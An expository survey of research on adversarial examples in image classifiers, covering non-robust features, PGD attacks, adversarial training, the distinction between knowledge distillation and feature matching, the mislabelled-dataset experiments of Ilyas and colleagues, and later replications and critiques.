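# Distilling non-robust features to isolate a neural network's adversarial vulnerability

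## Adversarial examples, non-robust features and three uses of the word distillation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a neural network misclassifies it. The most studied case is the image classifier, a network that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a probability for each label in a set. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises a photograph of a panda but misclassifies an altered copy that looks identical to a person.

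*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced adversarial vulnerability to non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the label on ordinary data but that a small change can erase or reverse. If this is right, the network has learned its vulnerability, and researchers should be able to extract it, compare it between networks, transfer it to another network or prevent a network from learning it. They have tried all of this, mostly on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as frog and truck. They often call the extraction step "distillation", a word that already had another meaning in machine learning.

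### How an attack finds its perturbation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every image they tried. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, perturbations with an average size of 0.058 (pixels run from 0 to 1) reduced a small network's accuracy to zero, while random noise of nearly twice that size caused no errors.

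Later work usually fixes the limit first and looks for the most damaging change inside it. The limit is the perturbation budget, epsilon (ε). Most often it caps the change to each pixel value separately, which mathematicians write as a bound on the ℓ∞ norm. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255, about 0.03, or eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The attacker then has a maximisation problem:

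$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation and θ the network's weights. L is the loss, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that a single step is often enough to produce an adversarial example. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The paper's explanation is that small changes add up across many inputs. A unit that sums n weighted inputs, with weights of average size m, changes by εmn when every input moves by ε in the unfavourable direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a limit of 8/255 per value can move such a sum by about 96 times the average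 weight size, while each value moves by at most about 3% of its range.

The standard attack today repeats this step. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, starts from a random point within the budget and applies the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, pulls back any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the worst an attacker can do with gradients alone. It is no proof, since a rare and much worse perturbation could have escaped every restart.

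PGD needs the target's gradients and therefore its weights, which makes it a white-box attack. An attacker without the weights can run PGD on a substitute network, called a surrogate, and hope that the result also fools the target. Such transfer attacks work because networks tend to share weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen this on MNIST, where perturbations made for one network caused a 20.3% error rate in another with half as many units per layer. Random noise had not affected that second network.

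Machine-learning papers generally call transfer attacks "black-box". In its taxonomy of attacks, however, the US standards institute, NIST (2025), reserves that term for attackers who know almost nothing about the system, and uses "gray-box" for those with partial knowledge, such as access to similar training data. An attacker who trains a surrogate on the target's own dataset fits the gray-box description better.

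### Training against the attack

Adversarial training is the main defence. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one formula with the attack nested inside the training:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Each training step first runs PGD against the current weights to find an approximate solution to the inner problem. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images.

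On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their network reached 87.3% clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images), against 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 45.8% under 20 steps of white-box PGD. Under a weaker attack of seven steps, it scored 50.0% when the attacker used the network's own gradients, 64.2% when the perturbations came from a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy with ordinary training. Testing only with the ordinary copy would therefore have made the network seem almost as accurate under attack as on unaltered images. A robust accuracy means little without the attack, the budget and the source of the perturbations.

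Robust models have improved since, but they are still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, which tests them with four attacks at 8/255. On average, they have 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. The most robust model has 93.6% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier, and 75.28% robust accuracy, so under attack it still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images.

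### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Why should robustness cost accuracy at all? The answer that Ilyas and colleagues give starts from a deliberately broad definition. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. Labels y are +1 or −1, and Δ(x) is the set of perturbations that the budget allows. Then:

- f is **ρ-useful**, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label: $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho$.
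- f is **γ-robustly useful**, for some γ > 0, if it still does after the worst perturbation of each input: $\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$.
- f is a **useful, non-robust feature** if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can turn its correlation with the label negative.

Ordinary training rewards a feature for its usefulness alone, so a network picks up robust and non-robust features without distinction.

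A toy problem from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) makes the definitions concrete. Each input consists of 401 numbers. The first equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other 400 is a weak clue to the label. Given the label, it is normally distributed with mean 0.2 times the label and standard deviation 1, and is independent of the other numbers.

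One weak clue has the right sign only 58% of the time. Averaging all 400 keeps the mean at 0.2 times the label but shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√400, or 0.05. The mean is then four standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the average has the right sign 99.997% of the time. To be accurate, a classifier should use the average and mostly ignore the first number.

An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.4 can shift every weak clue by that much against the label. This moves the mean of the clues' average from 0.2 to −0.2 times the label, four standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and the average's accuracy falls to 0.003%. The same shift reduces a first number of 1 to 0.6, which doesn't change its sign, so the first number remains 95% accurate.

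| Feature | Clean accuracy | Correlation with label (ρ) | Accuracy after a shift of 0.4 | Worst-case correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 95% | 0.90 | 95% | 0.50 |
| One weak clue | 58% | 0.20 | 42% | −0.20 |
| Average of 400 weak clues | 99.997% | 0.97 | 0.003% | −0.97 |

The most useful feature in the table is also the most dangerous. But whether a feature is non-robust depends on the perturbation budget. With a budget of 0.1, the average would still have a mean of 0.1 times the label and be right 97.7% of the time, so it would count as robustly useful.

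Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier in their setting faces this trade-off. If the budget is at least twice the mean of a weak clue and the first number is right 95% of the time, a classifier with clean error d has robust accuracy of at most 19d. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and a clean accuracy as high as the average's allows about 0.06%. They also proved that, for a standard type of linear classifier on data like these, ordinary training gives above 99% clean accuracy and below 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the first number and has 95% accuracy on both measures. More data would not help, because the trade-off comes from the data distribution.

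The toy model also explains why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. A classifier trained on a new sample from the same distribution will learn the same weak clues, so the same shift will fool it. But the toy model cannot establish that photographs have this structure. Nobody has a list of the features in CIFAR-10, and Tsipras and colleagues leave open whether a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for real datasets.

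Ilyas and colleagues themselves acknowledge that their definition of a useful, non-robust feature is looser than the intuition behind it. For example, the sum of a robust, useful feature and a brittle pattern unrelated to the label can meet the definition. They argue that their experiments rule this out in practice, since a network trained on such features would not have generalised. They also accept that some adversarial examples may have other causes.

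### Knowledge distillation

Distillation usually means training one network, the student, to match another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Their aim was compression, and adversarial examples played no part in it. A large network, or an ensemble of several whose outputs are averaged, takes a lot of computation to run, and they wanted a small network that behaves like it.

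The student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities as well as from the correct label. A network computes a raw score z for each class, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

T is the temperature, normally 1. Take three classes with logits 8, 3 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.993, 0.007 and 0.0003, and the student would learn little beyond the winning label. At T = 4 they become 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, which makes it plain that the teacher finds the second class a likelier mistake than the third. The loss combines both sources:

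$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + \lambda\,H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big)$$

H is cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between two sets of probabilities. p is the teacher's output, q is the student's, and λ is a weight that Hinton and colleagues found worked best when small. The first term's gradients shrink as 1/T² when the temperature T rises, and the factor T² offsets this.

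On MNIST, a small network made 146 test errors with ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained to match a larger network's outputs at a temperature of 20. The larger network made 67 errors. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they raised a single bias term, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the larger network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

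So a student can inherit things that are not in any of its training labels, and these might well include non-robust features. The formula does not determine whether they do, because it compares teacher and student only on unaltered images, and two networks that agree on those can disagree on slightly altered ones.

The student may also match the teacher's activations, the values computed in its inner layers. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) counts this as knowledge distillation, along with methods that match only the relative positions of examples. The survey warns that these methods succeed only if the matched quantities carry transferable information rather than quirks of one teacher, a warning that also applies to adversarial work.

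### Two other procedures with the same name

In research on adversarial examples, "distilling" features often involves no student. One such procedure alters an image. The researcher takes a fixed network, a target image x and an unrelated starting image, and changes the pixels of the starting image until the network's activations on it resemble those on x:

$$\min_{z} \| g(z) - g(x) \|_2$$

Here g gives the activations of a chosen layer and z is the image being altered. Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets this way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call the procedure "feature distillation" in *DVERGE*, a method for training ensembles, and require z to stay within a distance ε of the starting image. With that limit the procedure is an adversarial attack, as they acknowledge, because z still looks like the starting image but the network should give it the label of x. "Feature matching"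 is a clearer name, since the procedure changes the image and keeps the network's weights fixed, whereas knowledge distillation changes the weights and keeps the images fixed.

The other procedure sorts the parts of a single network, without training a student network or changing any images. Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, use "distilling" to mean dividing the channels of one layer (a channel is the output of one learned filter) into robust and non-robust groups, according to how much noise can be added to each before the prediction gets worse.

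Only training a student network is knowledge distillation in the usual sense. The three procedures produce different objects (a second network, an altered image, and a list of channels), so a finding about one does not apply to the others.

### What would count as success

Yang and colleagues write that DVERGE "isolates the adversarial vulnerability" of each network. It is unclear whether DVERGE or comparable experiments isolated what an attacker uses. An altered image that fools a network proves that the network has a weakness near that image, but not whether the image also carries other information about the network, or whether an attacker who starts from a different image would exploit the same pattern. A better test would be to remove or change the extracted features and see whether attacks fail or succeed accordingly.

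Whether the result helped with diagnosis or defence is a separate question. A useful diagnosis would predict which networks are vulnerable to the same attack, or locate the part of a network that causes the vulnerability. A useful defence would raise robust accuracy against an attacker who knows about the defence, while losing less clean accuracy than adversarial training does. A method can block transfer attacks without isolating anything in particular, and a researcher could identify a network's non-robust features exactly and still be unable to remove them without losing the accuracy they provide.

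## Training sets built from one network's features

CIFAR-10 has no list of its features, so nobody can delete the non-robust ones by hand. Ilyas and colleagues instead built four new training sets, each from the features that one trained network relies on. They trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on the original photographs. They made two of the sets by feature matching, using an adversarially trained network for the robust set and an ordinary one for the non-robust set. The other two, the random-label set and the fixed-label set, consist of adversarial examples labeled with the attacker's target class instead of the correct one.

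The baseline networks were ResNet-50s, a standard convolutional design with 50 layers. Besides CIFAR-10, the team used restricted ImageNet, which sorts larger photographs into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. They limited the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on restricted ImageNet. A perturbation of norm 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by 0.009, or about two brightness levels. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, so robust accuracies at the team's limits are higher than they would be at 8/255.

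### Feature matching, step by step

A ResNet-50 turns an image into 2,048 activations in its penultimate layer, and its last layer only computes weighted sums of them. Ilyas and colleagues therefore treat these activations as the features that the network uses. To build one training image for CIFAR-10, they:

1. take a training photograph, say of a dog, and record the network's penultimate activations on it;
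2. draw a starting photograph at random from the training set, without regard to the dog's label (suppose it shows a truck);
3. compute how each pixel of the truck affects the distance between its activations and the dog's, and move the pixels by a fixed ℓ2 distance of 0.1 in the direction that reduces it;
4. clip any pixel value that has left the range from 0 to 1, and repeat for 1,000 steps in total;
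5. store the altered truck with the label "dog".

On restricted ImageNet, the procedure took 2,000 steps of length 1. Nothing keeps the result close to the starting image of a truck. A thousand steps of length 0.1 could cover a distance of 100, and an all-black CIFAR-10 image is only 55 away from an all-white one.

The aim is a distribution $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}$ in which the features that network C uses, written F_C, are as useful as before and all others are useless:

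$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\widehat{\mathcal{D}}}[f(x)\,y] = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[f(x)\,y] & \text{if } f \in F_C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Matching the activations satisfies the first line. The random starting image is meant to satisfy the second. Trucks, for example, serve as starting images for every label equally often, so whatever remains of the truck does not help predict the label. This works only if the pixel changes do not alter the features outside F_C. Ilyas and colleagues state this as an assumption, since they have no access to those features.

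How the altered truck looks depends on which network is used. Small pixel changes barely affect the activations of an adversarially trained network, so the procedure has to change the truck a lot to match the dog's activations, and the result looks related to a dog. An ordinary network also responds to faint patterns, so gradient descent can match its activations by adding those patterns while the image still looks like a truck. The robust set therefore looks roughly correctly labelled to a person, while the non-robust set looks mislabelled.

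All this assumes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tested this in a toy setting where the features are known. Small networks had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. Thirty of the features were 30 times as strong as the other 70, so an attack could easily erase the weak ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels, including two at which ordinary training kept all 100. But these networks reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them, and a weak signal is only a rough proxy for non-robustness.

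### Robustness from ordinary training

These are the accuracies that Ilyas and colleagues report on the CIFAR-10 test set:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
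| Ordinary, robust set started from random noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary, non-robust set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, non-robust set started from random noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust set raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.49% to 48.20%. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 PGD steps or a different loss function, lowered the result by no more than 2%. Because only the training images had changed, the vulnerability cannot come entirely from the architecture or the training algorithm. The non-robust set, a control made by the same procedure, gave similar clean accuracy but no robustness, so feature matching alone does not explain the gain.

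Training on the robust set still gives less than a third of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at a budget of 0.5. Ilyas and colleagues examined the drop in robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25. Their network had 77.33% robust accuracy on the robust set, 62.49% on new images made in the same way from test photographs, and 48.27% on the unaltered test photographs. About half of the drop therefore comes from a failure to generalise to new images of the same kind, and the other half from the difference between altered and real images.

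In a replication, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) rebuilt all four CIFAR-10 sets and attacked the resulting networks, limiting the change to each pixel (*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*). Their ResNet-50 trained normally on the robust set had 84.5% clean accuracy and 42.2% robust accuracy at a limit of 3/255. At the usual 8/255, its robust accuracy was only 2.0%, the same as for the network trained on the non-robust set. An adversarially trained network had 61.6% robust accuracy at 8/255.

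To find out why, Crawford and colleagues ran feature matching again, this time on the network that had learned from the robust set. The new images mostly resembled their starting images, as in a non-robust set. If the network had learned only robust features, they should have resembled their targets. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the robust set still contains useful non-robust features, and that ordinary training learns them again. In their view, a feature depends on how a network processes its input, so a dataset cannot force a network to use the robust version. The images were compared by eye, but the fall to 2.0% would be hard to explain if the training set contained no non-robust features.

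### A dog with the label "cat"

The mislabelled sets test the opposite claim, that non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues start with an ordinary network and a photograph of a dog. For the random-label set they draw a target class at random, say "cat", and run 100 steps of PGD to find the image within the budget that the network most confidently calls a cat:

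$$x_{adv} = \underset{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L_C(x', t)$$

Here t is the target class and L_C is the loss of the ordinary network. The altered image still looks like a dog to a person, but they label it "cat". They do the same for every other training image and train a new network from scratch on only the altered images. They then test the new network on images of real cats.

In the random-label set, images labelled "cat" show all ten kinds of object about equally often, and they mainly share a perturbation towards "cat". A second network trained on this set can recognise real cats only if the perturbations contain features that real cats also have. If the perturbations just exploited quirks of the first network, the second network would learn those quirks, which wouldn't help it classify real photographs.

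The fixed-label set is a harder test. Each image's target label is the class after its original one in the dataset's order, so every dog is labeled "frog", every cat "deer" and every bird "cat". Visible content therefore predicts the training label perfectly but predicts the wrong class at test time. A network that learned from visible content would classify a real cat as a deer, while one that learned from the perturbations would classify it correctly.

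On the CIFAR-10 test set, with correct labels, the new networks reached 63.3% after training on the random-label set and 43.7% after training on the fixed-label set. Random guessing would score 10%. On a newer test set, CIFAR-10.1, they reached 55% and 44%. On restricted ImageNet they reached 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for training on the original data. However, 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories in restricted ImageNet are dogs, so unless the test set was balanced, always answering "dog" would score about 58%, and 64.4% would be closer to a trivial score than it looks. The fixed-label set doesn't train a network to do that, though, because its images labeled "dog" all show insects.

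Ilyas and colleagues also measured how often the network trained on the CIFAR-10 fixed-label set chose the class after the correct one, as the visible content of its training images would suggest. It did so for 16.2% of the test images and chose the correct class for 43.7%, so the perturbations influenced it more than the objects in the pictures did. When the perturbations were made with an adversarially trained network instead, the resulting set led to the next class being chosen for 65.5% of the test images and the correct class for 5.8%. Perturbations of the same size carry much less class information when they come from a robust network.

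With random labels, the perturbations from the robust network still produced 25.2% accuracy, well above chance, so a small perturbation can evidently carry some robust information. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the fixed-label set guards against this because a small perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature that already points to the wrong label.

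Other groups have obtained similar results. Crawford and colleagues used the same architecture. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, used a WideResNet, which has fewer but wider layers, and tried three ways of limiting the perturbation.

| Experiment on CIFAR-10 | Random-label set | Fixed-label set |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, ℓ2 limit | 63.3% | 43.7% |
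| Crawford and colleagues | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Kumano and colleagues, ℓ2 limit | 77.1% | 42.8% |
| Kumano and colleagues, limit per pixel value (ℓ∞) | 77.2% | 51.5% |
| Kumano and colleagues, limit on the number of pixels changed (ℓ0) | 54.9% | 16.8% |

The effect extends beyond everyday photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on medical data with a small WideResNet. It found that networks can learn useful non-robust features there too, judged by whether the second network beats random guessing on the original test set.

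Together these experiments are strong evidence that useful non-robust features exist and that ordinary networks learn them. These features are useful on average over many images, but they may mislead a network on some of them. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identified a set of unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones.

### Which architectures learn from the perturbations

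Ilyas and colleagues used the fixed-label set to test whether attacks transfer because networks share non-robust features. They trained five architectures on the set, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. They also measured how often adversarial examples made on the ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks of each architecture. The architectures that learned more from the fixed-label set were also fooled more often. The pattern held when they counted only attacks that produced the intended wrong label.

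Five architectures are a small sample, and the two measurements are not fully independent, since both depend on how strongly an architecture responds to the ResNet-50's perturbations. But the result does connect transfer to learning, because another architecture can learn to classify real photographs from the same perturbations that fool it.

### Why Ilyas and colleagues do not call it model distillation

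Ilyas and colleagues accept that feature matching can be seen as a form of distillation, but they distinguish it from knowledge distillation, which changes the training objective. They changed only the training images and kept ordinary labels and training. Because the objective stayed the same, they can attribute the new network's robustness to the data. If they had distilled a robust teacher in the usual way, the student's robustness could have come from the new objective.

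They also distinguish their work from dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images designed to reproduce a particular network's weights. Networks with other architectures gave the same results on the robust and non-robust sets, which would be surprising if the images merely encoded the first network's weights.

The first network has a large influence on the outcome because every training image is made by taking many gradient steps through it. Engstrom and colleagues call this "feature distillation", meaning that the new network uses the same features as the old one. This dependence also limits the robust set as a defence, because building the set requires an adversarially trained network, which is already more robust than any network later trained on the set.

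### Why a network can learn from perturbations alone

Kumano and colleagues gave the first theoretical account of the mislabelled experiments. It covers a network with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled +1 and −1. They start from a known theorem: if the training images x₁ to x_N are nearly orthogonal, meaning almost uncorrelated with one another, then after long enough training the network makes the same decisions as a linear function,

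$$f(z) = \langle w, z\rangle, \qquad w = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \lambda_k\, y_k\, x_k$$

where z is any input, y_k is the label of image k and every λ_k is positive. The best attack on a linear function moves the image along w. For target label t_n, the perturbation of image n is therefore ε t_n w/‖w‖. This is a weighted sum of all the training images, each with the sign of its correct label. It may look like noise, but it contains a blurred summary of the whole training set.

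Now train a second network on the perturbed images with the target labels. If they too are nearly orthogonal, the same theorem applies, and the decision function becomes

$$f_{adv}(z) = \frac{\sum_n \mu_n\, t_n \langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n \mu_n} + \varepsilon\,\frac{f(z)}{\|w\|}$$

with new positive weights μ_n. The first term comes from the mislabelled images and the second from their perturbations. Each perturbation contains its target label once, and training multiplies it by that label again. Since t_n² = 1, the label drops out and all the perturbations push in the direction of the original classifier. The images have random signs and largely cancel.

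For a test image that correlates weakly with many training images, the first term is at most of order d/N and the second is of order d/√N, where d is the number of pixel values and N is the number of training images. With enough training images, the second term, which comes from the perturbations, outweighs the first, and the two networks' predictions match. The guarantee fails for an input that closely resembles a few training images and has little in common with the rest.

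This explanation of the random-label result is appealing, but it does not extend easily to fixed labels. With two classes, a fixed wrong label is always the opposite one, so the images' contributions no longer cancel and instead oppose those of the perturbations. Kumano and colleagues can handle this case only by also assuming that ordinary classifiers focus on non-robust features, which is close to what the fixed-label experiment was meant to establish. Orthogonality is also a demanding condition because it forces the perturbation budget to shrink as the training set grows, whereas budgets in practice do not depend on the number of images.

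The theory predicts that a network should learn even better from perturbations added to pure noise than from perturbations added to photographs, because noise has no misleading content. Experiments only partly support this. On artificial data with 10,000 dimensions and 10,000 noise samples, accuracy reached 99%. On MNIST it was between 27.9% and 33.2%, depending on the type of limit on the perturbations, and on CIFAR-10 it was about 10%, which is chance. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too unlike natural images for the network to extract features that carry over.

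In a second paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) remove the orthogonality condition. They allow any data distribution and use an ordinary one-step gradient attack, but they require a very wide hidden layer. In such a network each weight barely moves during training, which makes the mathematics almost linear. They again find that a perturbation is a weighted sum of training images, plus a small remainder.

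The two networks provably agree on an input, with high probability, if simplified versions of both give sufficiently decisive outputs with the same sign. The same-sign condition assumes a good part of the conclusion, although it holds when the input correlates consistently with the training images of one class. A higher input dimension always helps, while more images, longer training or a larger budget help only up to a point.

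The required width grows at least with the square of the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 that is more than nine million hidden units, ignoring constant factors, though about 100 units were enough in tests on 100-dimensional artificial data. Both papers concern shallow networks, where the features in a perturbation are raw combinations of training images. They explain how a perturbation can carry class information but do not address whether that information is non-robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

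Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose a different mechanism in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. On their account, an attacker changes a target feature by slightly activating many others that overlap with it. These other features are themselves useful, so a network trained on the perturbations learns something that works on clean images. In their experiments on toy networks, changing either superposition or vulnerability changed the other, which supports a link between the two. Their account of the mislabelled training sets is only a plausible interpretation of an existing result.

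### Whether all adversarial examples use these features

Ilyas and colleagues accept that the four training sets cannot settle this question. Overfitting or other flaws in a particular network may also produce adversarial examples. One of the 2019 replies to their paper presented adversarial examples from which a new network learns almost nothing useful.

Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is. For each ResNet-50 they attacked on CIFAR-10, they trained four more with the same procedure but different random starting weights. They then scored how much the average output of those four differed between the original image and the adversarial one. A score near 0 means the perturbation hardly affects the other networks and so exploits a quirk of the attacked network. A score of 1 means the other networks' average output differs as much as it does between two clean images from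 the two classes.

| Budget per pixel value | Robust accuracy of the target | Successful attacks with a score below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Almost every successful attack at the usual budget of 8/255 changed something that independently trained networks also respond to, but most successful attacks at 1/255 did not. The 8/255 result fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues for standard attacks on ordinary networks. However, PGD keeps raising the attacker's objective after it has found a misclassification, so this result doesn't mean that the attacker needed shared features. At 3/255, the target network already misclassified more than 96% of the test images, and about two in five of the successful attacks left the other networks nearly unaffected.

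## Tests of what those training sets contain

A network trained only on mislabelled images can classify real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues took this as evidence that adversarial perturbations contain useful, non-robust features. In August 2019 the online journal Distill published a discussion of their paper, in which other researchers tested what else a new network might learn from such images. Engstrom and colleagues replied for the original team.

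### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, used no perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then used it to label all 50,000 training images and discarded every image it labelled correctly. This left 18,768 images, all with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set.

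A network trained on the wrong labels can still learn the right classes because the first network's mistakes follow a pattern. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and therefore labels a horse in a field "frog". A new network trained on such mistakes will learn the same association, which helps it to recognise real frogs.

Wallace then removed even the right kind of picture. He trained a small network on MNIST, the handwritten digits, to 99.1% accuracy, and used it to label Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing. The labels made no sense to a person: a dress, for example, became an 8. A new network trained on the clothing with these labels scored 91.04% on handwritten digits that it had never seen, and 94.5% when Wallace rescaled the clothing images to match the brightness statistics of MNIST. Hinton and colleagues had seen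 something similar when their student recognised 3s without training on any, but their student had the teacher's full probabilities to learn from. Wallace's network had only the winning label for each image. (Subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from unrelated data, is a later relative of this result.)

Wallace's last demonstration used 32 random points in a square, each with a random label. A small network memorised all 32. Wallace moved points by up to 0.12 in each direction until the network's prediction changed, gave them the new, wrong labels, and trained a second network on the result. It classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly. Random guessing would do at least that well about 1% of the time. Because the original labels followed no general rule, the second network must have done this by recovering part of the first network's decision boundary.

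Wallace concludes that training on the mislabelled sets of Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of learning from prediction errors, and an indirect form of model distillation. Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network to make the data, so the data contains information about that network.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that feature distillation is their own hypothesis, and that it could not have worked if the features were useless on real photographs. They also doubt that images labeled to match a network's predictions are enough to reconstruct the network. This works for a linear classifier, which a few points determine completely, but a deep network can fit far more labels than its training set contains. They cite a failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise.

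The two sides disagree less than it seems. Wallace's labels came from a network's predictions, so the labels themselves carried information, whereas in the random-label set only the perturbations can. But Wallace is right that this information comes through one trained network, and his clothing experiment is a reason not to infer what a training set contains from the accuracy it produces. Good accuracy on real photographs proves that the perturbations carry something useful that the first network had learned, but not that it is non-robust.

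### Robust features in the random-label set

A small perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can shift one slightly. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can change it by at most 0.1. When labels are random, half of the images labelled "cat" show dogs, so before the attack the feature has no correlation with the label. The attack moves the feature 0.1 towards each image's label, which raises the correlation from 0 to 0.1. This correlation is weak but has the right sign, so a network that learns it will classify unaltered cats and dogs correctly. With fixed labels, every dog is labelled "cat" and every cat "dog". The attack then only weakens the correlation from −1 to −0.9, and a network would learn to associate the feature with the wrong class.

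Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much of this happens on CIFAR-10. He needed features whose robustness he could prove, so he used the ten outputs of a robust linear classifier, one per class. Each output is a weighted sum of pixel values, f(x) = w·x. A perturbation of ℓ2 norm ε can change it by at most ε‖w‖, so the effect of the worst attack can be calculated without searching for it. Goh checked two conditions at ε = 0.25. Each feature had to stay useful for at least one class after the worst perturbation, and the classifier's prediction had to stay the same under every perturbation up to that size for at least 80% of the test images.

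He then trained a linear classifier on each mislabelled set, using only these ten numbers as input, and tested it on the original test images. It scored 23.5% after training on the random-label set and 6.81% after training on the fixed-label set, which is below the 10% expected from guessing.

The 23.5% is a lower bound on the leak, because ten linear features are a crude summary of an image and a deep robust network might extract more. Goh compares it with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the wrong total. Ilyas and colleagues reported 63.3% for the random-label set on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% for restricted ImageNet. Measured from the 10% expected by chance, the leak is 13.5 of 53.3 percentage points, or about a quarter. Ilyas and colleagues had already obtained 25.2% accuracy, close to Goh's 23.5%, using perturbations made with a robust network.

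The fixed-label set does well on this test, as its designers intended. Goh considers it plausible that models trained on it get most of their accuracy from non-robust features.

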